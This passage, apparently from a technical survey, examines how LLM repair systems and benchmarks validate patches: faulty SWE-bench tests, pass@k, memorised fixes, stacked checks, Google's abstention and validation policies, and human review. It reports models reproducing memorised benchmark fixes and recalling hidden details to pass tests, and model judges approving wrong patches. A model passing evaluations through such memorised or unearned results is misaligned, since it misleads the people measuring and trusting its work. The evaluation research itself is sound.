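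The filter therefore lost no repair in this test, and it raised the average repair rate from 62% to 76%. When Li and colleagues removed the remaining irrelevant methods by hand, the rate rose to 79%. But the test was small. A rate of 62% means the model repaired at least 27 programs without the filter, and zero losses among 27 is still consistent with a true loss rate of up to about 10%.

Removing JPF's bug report from the prompt also made little difference. With the filtered code, the model scored 76% with or without the report; with the full code, it scored 62% with the report and 61% without. But JPF had already exposed the bug in all 43 programs, so these results don't show what the model could do with bugs that JPF misses. Li and colleagues could have tested this by giving the model the ten excluded programs without a report and having people judge the patches.

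Other systems lose more repairs at this stage. Shen and colleagues found that Buttercup's search for relevant code returned nothing in 23.5% of PatchBench tasks, and Buttercup produced no patch for those tasks.

### The model and the budget

When a model has the right code and still fails, it has often misunderstood the bug. Li and colleagues had five people vote on whether the model's explanation identified the real cause. The explanation was correct in 79% of cases and the repair in 76%, so most failures began with a wrong diagnosis. The voters did not always agree, because a concurrency bug can have several reasonable explanations. In one program, `loseNotify`, the model found the cause but its patch did not fully rule out the deadlock.

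The prompt also affects this stage. Replacing ConFixAgent's instructions with a short request to look for concurrency bugs and fix them lowered the repair rate from 76% to 58%. Asking the model to locate the bug and repair it in two separate steps gave 65%. A low repair rate may therefore reflect the instructions as much as the model.

The last possibility is that the system was on its way to a correct patch when it had to stop. Shen and colleagues tested this by raising the spending limit for each PatchBench task from $5 to $25:

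| Agent and model | Solved with $5 | Solved with $25 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 61.5% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 56.8% | 58.2% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.1% | 46.4% |

Codex solved 61.5% of tasks at $15 and no more after that. At $25, no agent ran out of money on more than 1.4% of tasks. The budget therefore accounts for only about two percentage points of the loss, and a larger one would not solve most of the unsolved tasks, including the 67 that none of the 11 agents solved.

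### How a test refuses a correct patch

Either the repair system's own checker or a benchmark's hidden tests can reject a correct patch. In the first case, the user may never get a repair. In the second, a repaired bug is counted as unrepaired, so the system's measured completeness is too low. Most of the evidence on false rejection concerns benchmarks.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a February 2026 audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems (27.6%). OpenAI chose these problems because the model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

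| Finding | Problems | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| The tests enforce details of one implementation | 49 | 35.5% |
| The tests check functionality that the description omits | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other serious faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| Total with a serious fault | 82 | 59.4% |

OpenAI summarises this by saying that at least 59.4% of the audited problems have tests that reject correct solutions. The first two rows, which clearly describe such tests, add up to 54%. Both figures are percentages of the audited problems, not of the whole benchmark.

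The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no correct patch could pass their tests, a system that repaired every bug would score only 83.6%. When OpenAI published the audit, the best score was already 80.9%.

One of the 82 problems comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Users wanted its class diagrams to show the types that programmers had declared. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it by name, but that name does not appear in the task description. A patch that puts the same code in a function called `read_type_hint` could produce correct diagrams, but the test file would fail to load, so every test in it would fail.

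In another problem, from SymPy, the function `nthroot_mod` missed a solution to certain equations. The developers fixed this along with two other issues, and their tests cover all three. The task describes only the first, so models often fix it correctly but fail the tests for the others.

These tests came from pull requests, in which developers submit a fix and its tests together. In a later review, from July 2026, OpenAI explains that developers write such tests to check one specific change, not to define what every correct solution must do. The tests can therefore contain arbitrary choices that the developers made:

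- **An exact value.** In Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, one example is a date field in Django that crashed when someone entered a huge year. The test requires the field to return the text "0-0-0". A patch that returns the user's input, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails.
- **A way of returning the result.** *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a program whose help message left out one option. An AI judge added the option, confirmed that the message now showed it, and still got a score of zero. The test requires the function `usage()` to return the message, whereas the program prints it.
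- **Formatting.** In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the task calls for one space and the hidden test expects two.

A test can require the wrong answer. The blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. The test passes only if the operator "is not one of" returns false for the number 3 and a list that doesn't contain 3, so a correct implementation, which returns true, fails.

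The July review covered SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement in February. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The 30% includes tasks with tests so weak that incomplete patches pass, so it is not a false rejection rate. Weak tests were the most common problem in the blog post's own audit of 100 random tasks, which used Claude. The benchmark can therefore understate completeness on some tasks and overstate it on others.

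### Measuring false rejection

A wrong patch that passes is enough to prove that a test is too weak, but when a patch fails, either the patch or the test may be wrong, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Running only the developers' own patch doesn't show whether the tests reject other correct patches, since the tests were made to accept that one.

Aggarwal and Hu gave two language models each task's description and tests, but not the developers' fix, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task if both models answered no. In a trial on tasks where the correct answer was already known, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those without. Across whole benchmarks, it flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro.

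The 30 best systems on SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The flagged tasks may have been harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the strict requirements in the flagged tests, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed the original versions. With the looser tests, 61% of them passed.

Some of the patches that passed may be wrong, because looser tests also accept more incorrect patches. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. The difference between 61% and 29% suggests that strict tests had rejected many correct patches, but it doesn't show how many. Counting all the newly passing patches would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each system's total, or up to 12 percentage points.

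How often this happens depends on how the benchmark's makers wrote the tasks. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) looked for tests that need a name, file path or exact text that the description doesn't give. Across four benchmarks, at least a third of the tasks had such a test when the descriptions were release notes or model-written summaries, but almost none did when people had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests.

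On a fifth benchmark, SWE-Milestone, Ding also removed a single hidden name from the reference solution, which stopped the tests from compiling in 126 of 128 cases. An otherwise correct solution that lacked the name would look like a complete failure.

A team can measure its checker's false rejection rate by asking several developers to fix the same bugs without seeing the tests. Reviewers confirm which patches are correct, and the rate is the share of correct patches that the checker rejects. If it rejects 3 of 20, the rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 36%. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting how many valid patches a check keeps alongside how many faults it finds, because adding tests can find more faults but also reject more valid patches.

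The cause of false rejection depends on the checker. JPF doesn't require particular names or messages, and every bug it reports is real. But it can still reject a correct patch if the program contains a second bug that the check exposes.

### Completeness in the limit

In one sense, a language model can already write every patch. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its output formula gives every possible token a probability above zero. The probability of a whole patch is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is above zero too. If a correct patch has probability *q* and the model makes *N* independent attempts, the chance of getting it at least once is

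1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

For any *q* above zero, this approaches 1 as *N* grows. The model is therefore complete in the limit, meaning it would eventually write any patch short enough to fit in its output.

A program that picks characters at random also has this property. Whether a model finds a correct patch in practice depends on the size of *q*. Suppose a correct patch has 50 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 90%. Then *q* is about 0.5%, and the model needs 194 attempts on average. Now suppose the model starts from a wrong diagnosis of the bug, so that ten of the tokens have a probability of only 10% and the other 40 have 95%. It would then need about 78 billion attempts on average, or almost 2,500 years at one per second. The chance of success is higher if many different texts are correct patches, but after a wrong diagnosis all of them may have tiny probabilities.

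Common sampling settings can make a correct patch less likely or rule it out. Many systems sample only from the most likely tokens, which gives all others a probability of zero and removes the guarantee. Others lower the "temperature", which makes likely tokens even more likely. At ConFixAgent's temperature of 0.2, the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is raised to the fifth power. If a correct token has a 10% chance and a wrong one 90%, the correct token's chance drops to about 1 in 59,000. ConFixAgent also sets a value called top-p to 1, which leaves every token available, although Li and colleagues write that it makes the model always choose the most probable one.

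The formula also assumes that *q* stays the same across attempts. In a loop with feedback, earlier failures can lead the model further from the right idea. If the chance of a correct patch is 10% on the first attempt and halves with each later attempt, the total chance stays below 20% no matter how many attempts the model makes.

Unlimited sampling makes a repair system complete only if its checker can accept a correct patch and reject every wrong one sampled before it. In the halting example, the model would soon write both possible answers, but no checker could always determine which is right.

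### What pass@k measures

Evaluators usually report pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* samples passes all the tests. If a model produces *n* samples for a bug and *c* of them pass, the standard estimate is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the share of possible groups of *k* samples in which every sample fails. With ten samples, two of which pass, there are 252 groups of five and 56 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 78%. Evaluators then average the result over all bugs.

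Reporting more than one value of *k* helps show how a system fails. Suppose one system always repairs half the bugs and never the other half, while another has a 50% chance of repairing each bug on each attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but pass@10 is still 50% for the first system and 99.9% for the second. More attempts would help only the second system, whereas the first needs a better model or better information about the bugs it never repairs.

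Pass@*k* differs from completeness in two ways. First, it counts passing patches rather than correct ones, so weak tests raise it and overly strict tests lower it. Second, it counts a bug as solved if any of the *k* samples passes the benchmark's hidden tests. A real system must choose a patch without access to those tests, so it may deliver a wrong one even when one of its candidates is correct.

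Although ConFixAgent allows up to five attempts, its repair rate is also not a pass@5. Pass@*k* assumes independent samples, but ConFixAgent's later attempts depend on feedback from earlier ones.

### Fixes that the model remembers

Most benchmarks use public bugs, so a model may reproduce a fix from its training data without working out the cause. When it does, measured completeness is higher than it would be on new bugs.

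Shen and colleagues looked for memorised fixes among patches for SEC-bench, a benchmark of 300 public vulnerabilities. They compared each model-written patch with the developers' patch using a similarity score they call DiffBLEU. Matching text in the changed lines counts for 60% of the score, and the structure and data flow of the surrounding code count for 40%. They ignored comments and the wording of messages, and treated a patch as probably memorised if it scored above 0.75.

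| Model | Alone | In an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% (Claude Code) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% (OpenHands) |
| Average | 11% | 25% |

The models working alone received the vulnerable code but could not run anything. Shen and colleagues suggest that agents produce more memorised patches because they see more of the project, which could help the model recall the fix. Another possible explanation is that agents write better patches because they can test their work. Better patches are more likely to resemble the developers' because some bugs, such as a missing bounds check, have only a few natural fixes.

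The 25% is therefore an estimate of suspiciously similar patches, and Shen and colleagues say it doesn't prove the models saw them in training. The share fell to almost zero on PatchBench, which relocates bugs and rewrites code. This drop supports their explanation, but PatchBench's fixes all lie away from the crash and may also be less obvious.

OpenAI found more direct evidence for SWE-bench Verified. It had GPT-5 prompt three other models for up to 15 turns per task to draw out memorized material. All three reproduced the developers' fix, or exact details of the task, for some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a four-line change to the astronomy library Astropy, including a comment word for word.

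A patch can also pass an unfair test because the model remembers details that the problem description omits. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, Django's tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the description doesn't specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. An equally capable model without that memory could fix the described problem and still fail the tests.

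To limit this effect, an evaluator can use bugs whose fixes appeared after the model's training data ended, or alter old bugs as Shen and colleagues did. ConFixAgent's evaluation did neither; its programs came from collections published between 2005 and 2018, and the model that repaired them dates from 2024. Li and colleagues found no public fix for some of the bugs and note that public datasets usually contain fixed snippets rather than whole programs, but accept that they cannot rule out memorisation.

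## Deciding what to accept: stricter checks, abstention and human review

A team that knows roughly how often its validated patches are wrong still has to decide which ones to use. It can add a stricter check, skip bugs the system will probably get wrong, or have people review the patches. All three reduce the number of wrong patches but can also exclude correct ones.

### What a second check gains and loses

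Suppose a system has 100 validated patches, of which 60 are correct. A second check passes 95% of the correct patches and 20% of the wrong ones:

| | Correct | Wrong | False validation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second check | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| After it | 57 | 8 | 12% |

The team avoids 32 wrong patches and loses three correct repairs. If a wrong patch does *c* times as much harm as a correct one does good, the net benefit of the patches is 60 − 40*c* without the second check and 57 − 8*c* with it. The check is worthwhile whenever *c* is above 3/32 (about 0.09), as it will be for almost any software that people rely on.

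Each added check can reject more correct patches. Ten independent checks that each keep 95% of correct patches would together keep about 60%.

The team has to measure the 95% and 20% figures on patches that have already passed the first check. A fuzzer may catch 80% of all wrong patches but far fewer of those that have passed an hour of similar fuzzing.

### When both checks share a mistake

Now suppose a model misreads the bug, writes a patch from that misreading, and then writes the tests for the second check from it too. The tests will accept the patch because they expect the same wrong behaviour. The table assumes that the tests pass every wrong patch of this kind and 20% of the other wrong patches:

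| Wrong patches that share a mistake with the tests | Wrong patches that pass | False validation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 8 | 12% |
| 10 of 40 | 16 | 22% |
| 20 of 40 | 24 | 30% |
| 40 of 40 | 40 | 41% |

In the last row, the second check makes things worse, since it rejects three correct patches and no wrong ones.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) found that tests a model generates after writing faulty code often contain the same faults. These tests detected only 14% of faults, significantly fewer than tests generated independently of the code.

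Giving the test writer better information can help, even with the same model. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, had models write code, test it and revise it until the tests passed. They varied only whether the test writer received the specification as a checklist of rules, and kept the number of tests, the test-writing model and the loop the same. With the checklist, the loop ended in correct code 38 percentage points more often for each of three Claude models. The tests caught more bugs and rejected correct code much less often.

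Few bug reports come with such a checklist, and one written by a model can repeat the misreading. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a bug report asked for numbers to appear without a decimal point in one situation. The repair agent changed a constant from true to false, which removed the decimal point everywhere. A second model call had written a specification for judging the patch, which named the right method but did not limit the change to that situation, so the judge accepted the patch even at its strictest setting.

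A team can use patches it has already audited to test whether two checks make the same mistakes. If one check accepts 30% of the wrong patches and the other accepts 20%, about 6% should pass both if their errors are independent. If 15% pass both, the second check adds much less than its own error rate suggests.

### Tests written against wrong patches

One way to strengthen a test suite is to find wrong patches that it accepts and write tests that reject them. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, did this for SWE-bench Verified. A language model receives the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests, and the method proceeds in four steps:

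1. The model writes new tests. It then loosens any that depend on details of the reference patch, such as an exact error message.
2. A program analysis finds the lines that affect the changed code or depend on it, within the same function or class. The model adds tests for those that no test has executed.
3. The model writes "mutants", which are plausible variations of the reference patch that pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each mutant is equivalent to the reference patch.
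4. If a non-equivalent mutant passes the new tests, the model writes a test to reject it. If an equivalent one fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

The 30 leading systems on the benchmark produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), and the top system's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. Much of the gain came from the first of the four steps. The tests from that step alone rejected patches in 190 of the 500 tasks, compared with 198 after the second step and 251 after all four.

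The tests also risked rejecting correct patches. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 whose new tests were tied to the reference patch, despite steps meant to prevent this. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but it is a share of tasks and doesn't show what share of correct patches the tests would have rejected. They corrected these tests before calculating the results above, but the 53 tasks still account for 501 of the 2,184 rejections.

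Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. One Django issue asked for the PostgreSQL client to pass its password through an environment variable, which has to be text. The reference patch converts the password to text first, but 25 patches did not. These patches passed the original test, which used only a text password, and failed a new test that used another type of value. But the requirement to support non-text passwords comes from the developers' code and does not appear in the paper's summary of the issue.

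The method needs a reference patch, so it can't check a patch for a new bug. A team could still use the method on bugs it has already fixed, to learn which kinds of wrong patch its tests miss.

### Judging a patch without a complete test

Other filters predict whether a patch is correct. *ComPass* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to do this from the code alone. It first trained the model to represent a piece of code and a rewritten version with the same meaning alike, for example when a `for` loop is turned into a `while` loop. It then trained the model on patches labelled correct or incorrect.

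On 2,274 patches for Java bugs, the classifier had an accuracy of 88.35%, a precision of 87.5% and a recall of 88.7%. These figures imply that it misjudges about 11% to 12% of the correct patches and a similar share of the wrong ones. In the example with 100 patches, it would keep about 53 of the 60 correct ones and about five of the 40 wrong ones, for a false validation rate of about 8%. It would remove more wrong patches than the hypothetical second check, but also more than twice as many correct ones. All the patches came from one benchmark, so the rates could be quite different elsewhere.

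An older filter, PATCH-SIM, shows how much such rates can vary. It relies on the assumption that a correct patch mostly preserves how passing tests execute. According to Wu and colleagues, it rejected none of 29 correct machine-generated patches in its original evaluation. In a later study, it rejected three out of ten correct patches and caught only 210 of 493 wrong ones.

Wu and colleagues also report how filtering changed the results of ten repair tools. Without a filter, the tools' top-ranked patch was correct in 176 cases. This number fell to 127 with PATCH-SIM but rose to 185 with another filter, PRISM. A filter can increase this number because removing a wrong top-ranked patch may move a correct one into first place.

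General language models can also act as judges, but their published scores often omit the most useful number, the false validation rate (the share of accepted patches that are wrong). *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) compares a model's verdicts on Linux kernel patches for 79 bugs with human verdicts. The model's accuracy was about 90%, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 83%. If there was one patch per bug and F1 refers to the patches judged equivalent to the developers' fix, the model rightly accepted about 19 patches and made about eight mistakes. Its false validation rate could then be anywhere from zero, if all eight mistakes were good patches it rejected, to about 30%, if all eight were wrong patches it accepted.

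A judge can also be wrong about simple facts. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a model graded patches against a list of requirements for each fix. It rejected 219 of 504 patches that had passed the tests reproducing the bug. For five patches, its explanation mentioned compilation errors, although the patches must have compiled to pass the tests.

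A model can instead choose among several patches for the same bug. Team Atlanta gave a model the validated patches from three to ten agents and asked it to pick the one most likely to be correct. On bugs where at least one of these patches was wrong, the model's picks were correct more often than any single agent's patches for most group sizes, and tied with the best agent's for the rest. Three candidates were enough, and more did not reliably help. The team suggests that a good patch stands out next to one that only suppresses the crash. The method always returns one of the candidates, so it doesn't reduce the number of bugs that get a patch, but it returns a wrong patch if all the candidates are wrong.

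### Google's abstention and validation policies

Cambronero and colleagues tested two policies for Google's repair agent, meant to spare developers from reviewing bad patches. The first, bug abstention, determines whether the agent attempts a repair. A model reads only the bug report and predicts "success" or "failure". It is instructed to favour reports that describe the problem clearly, point to the relevant code and suggest a small fix. If the model gives "success" a probability below 50%, the agent doesn't attempt a repair.

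The second policy, patch validation, filters the finished patches. It first discards any patch that fails to build or breaks existing tests. A model then writes a specification for the fix from the bug report and the original version of the files that the agent edited. If the agent edited the wrong file, the specification is misdirected too. A second model call compares the patch with this specification and returns a verdict and a confidence score.

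The specification cut the share of wrong patches the judge accepted from 64% to 28%. Accepting only the top 25% of patches by confidence lowered this share to 13%, and accepting only the top 10% lowered it to 4%.

The test set consisted of 174 bugs reported by people, with 20 repair attempts each. A patch counted as correct if it passed a held-out test. The last two columns below are our calculation, which assumes that a developer reviews one randomly chosen patch for every bug that still has one:

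| Policy | Bugs with a patch left | Chance that the patch is correct | Correct patches | Wrong patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build and existing tests | 163 | 14% | 23 | 140 |
| Validation, top 25% | 107 | 21% | 22 | 85 |
| Validation, top 10% | 59 | 29% | 17 | 42 |
| Abstention and validation, top 25% | 25 | 35% | 9 | 16 |
| Abstention and validation, top 10% | 12 | 53% | 6 | 6 |

Validation alone removes many wrong patches and loses few repaired bugs, because each bug gets 20 attempts and often has another correct patch when the judge rejects one. With a single attempt there is no replacement, and the share of attempts that end in an accepted correct patch falls from about 11% with no filter to 7% when the filter keeps the top 25% and 4% when it keeps the top 10%.

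Abstention rejects more bugs that the agent could fix. The agent fixed 47 of the 174 bugs in at least one of its 20 attempts, but judging by the percentages in the paper, the policy kept only 17 of them. It also kept 21 of the 127 that the agent never fixed. But it saves the cost of attempting the rejected bugs, and it catches some cases that validation misses. Cambronero and colleagues suspect that seeing a patch makes a judge more likely to approve it, whereas the abstention model assesses the quality of the bug report.

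The results were more mixed for bugs reported by machines. For 198 crashes caused by missing values in Java, keeping the top 10% raised the share of acceptable patches from 38% to 62%. But it left only 21 bugs with a patch, compared with 135 after the build and test checks. By the same calculation, the number of acceptable patches falls from 51 to 13.

For bugs found by sanitizers, the same filter raised the share from 50% to 62%. A developer who instead looked at four unfiltered patches per bug had a 74% chance of finding a good one. Validation gave no benefit for data races. Cambronero and colleagues suggest that a patch that adds a lock can remove the race and pass the judge, but still be unacceptable to developers because it makes threads wait too long.

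These experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old, so the rates will differ for current models.

### OSS-Fuzz with CodeMender

Google has since built a repair pipeline for projects outside the company. OSS-Fuzz is its free service for fuzzing open-source software, and CodeMender is a security repair agent from Google DeepMind. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, announced on 29 July that Google had combined the two. The pipeline works like this:

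1. OSS-Fuzz finds a memory error in a C or C++ project and passes the crash details and source code to CodeMender.
2. CodeMender explores several possible causes in parallel and writes a patch.
3. The pipeline tests in an isolated environment whether the patched program compiles, no longer crashes and still passes its functionality tests.
4. Google engineers review the patch.
5. OSS-Fuzz attaches the patch to its vulnerability report for the project's maintainers.

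Google withholds patches from projects whose rules restrict AI-written code, and any project can opt out.

On PVBench, 2,952 patches passed automatic checks similar to those in step 3, but 42% of them then failed the developers' new tests. CodeMender may do much better, but the announcement gives neither a false validation rate nor the share of patches that maintainers accept. The engineers' review is therefore important, yet Kilian and Ingram describe it as "a temporary measure during this beta phase". If Google drops the review, the maintainers will be the first people to examine each patch.

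Some evidence suggests that maintainers find such patches useful. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that open-source projects had accepted many CodeMender patches, all of which human researchers had reviewed first. At the time, CodeMender revised its patches in response to a model judge, so the judge's final approval was not a held-out check. *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with Agentic AI in OSS Fuzz* describes a different agent that produced plausible patches for 61% to 72% of past OSS-Fuzz vulnerabilities. Projects have also merged several of its patches for new vulnerabilities. Neither source gives the share of patches that were wrong.

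*Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic's OSS Scanner sends unreviewed, model-written vulnerability reports to projects that opt in, which leaves the review to their maintainers. A wrong patch can do more harm than a wrong report, because it can add a new fault to the software as well as waste a maintainer's time.

### How much human review can do

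In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, 1Password researchers Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet warn against removing people from the patching process. They conclude from an experiment with six complex vulnerabilities that highly automated pipelines are currently more likely to change a program's behaviour, add vulnerabilities or hide existing ones than to fix known vulnerabilities.

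They also doubt that review is efficient for such bugs. Wheeler (2026), in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, an Open Source Security Foundation guide, quotes their argument that anyone who understands a vulnerability well enough to judge a patch could often have written a correct one. On this view, reviewers would spend most of their time rejecting bad code.

Their experiment probably makes automation look worse than it is. Besides the misleading prompts, some prompts forbade testing, according to a review by the security company Trail of Bits that Wheeler cites. In that review, 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied exploit, but the reviewers acknowledge that this figure greatly overstates the success rate.

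How much review time filtering saves depends on how many patches are wrong. In the Google example, someone who reviews every patch that passes the tests reads about six wrong patches for each correct one. With both policies at their strictest, the reviewer reads one wrong patch for each correct one, but the policies also remove most of the possible repairs. Filtering first makes sense when reviewers have too little time, but reviewers with plenty of time can find more repairs by reading more patches.

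### The cost of a wrong patch and the cost of waiting

The *c*/(1 + *c*) threshold for retries also applies to accepting a patch, where *c* is the harm of a wrong patch relative to the benefit of a correct one. At a 40% false validation rate, accepting a patch is worthwhile for *c* up to 1.5. The second check raises that limit to about 7. If *c* is higher, the team needs another check or a reviewer.

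The benefit of a correct patch depends on what happens if the bug stays. For security bugs, waiting is becoming more dangerous. Shen and colleagues cite a finding that software vendors took 52 days on average to fix vulnerabilities in 2021. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn public clues about a vulnerability into a working exploit, which leaves projects less time. This is a reason to patch faster, but also to take care, because an incomplete patch, once published, can show attackers where to look while the program is still vulnerable.

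| Harm of a wrong patch | Cost of leaving the bug | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | A layout error in an internal report | Accept after the existing tests pass, and decline vague bug reports |
| Low | High | A frequent crash in a service that is easy to roll back | Accept after a replay of the failure and the existing tests, release to a few users first, and keep looking for the cause |
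| High | Low | A rare display error in payment software | Wait for a held-out check and a reviewer, and decline if either leaves doubt |
| High | High | An exploitable flaw in a widely used library | Disable the affected feature or restrict access if possible, then run held-out checks and have an expert review the patch before release |

A proof can replace some of the testing in the last two rows if the team has a specification it trusts. The second row applies only if the team would notice a wrong patch. The team would easily notice a crash but might miss a lost bank withdrawal, and rolling back the code doesn't restore the balance.

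### What to write about an accepted patch

"The patch fixes the race" claims more than any check in a typical repair loop can establish. A better statement gives the checks, the executions or specification they covered, the number of attempts and the main gaps. For the bank account, it could be:

> The second of five permitted attempts compiles and passes all 412 existing tests. We ran it 6,000 times with one deposit and one withdrawal under a PCT scheduler set to depth 2, and it caused no failed assertions, exceptions or deadlocks. We have not tested more than two threads or other amounts, and nobody has reviewed the code.

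The statement should include the number of attempts, because a patch that passes on a later attempt is less reliable. It should also give the scheduler and its depth, so that a reader can work out what 6,000 runs can show. If the repair model wrote the assertion about the final balance, the statement should mention that too.

For a proof, the specification takes the place of the runs:

> On the third attempt, the prover showed that the function terminates and returns the sum from 1 to *n* for every *n* ≥ 0. The model could not edit the specification used in the proof. The proof treats integers as unbounded, so we have not checked for overflow.

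If the team has audited earlier patches that passed the same checks, it can add the false validation rate from that audit. For example, if eight of 65 such patches were wrong, the rate is 12%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 22%. That rate applies to the new patch only if the model, the checks and the kind of bug are similar.
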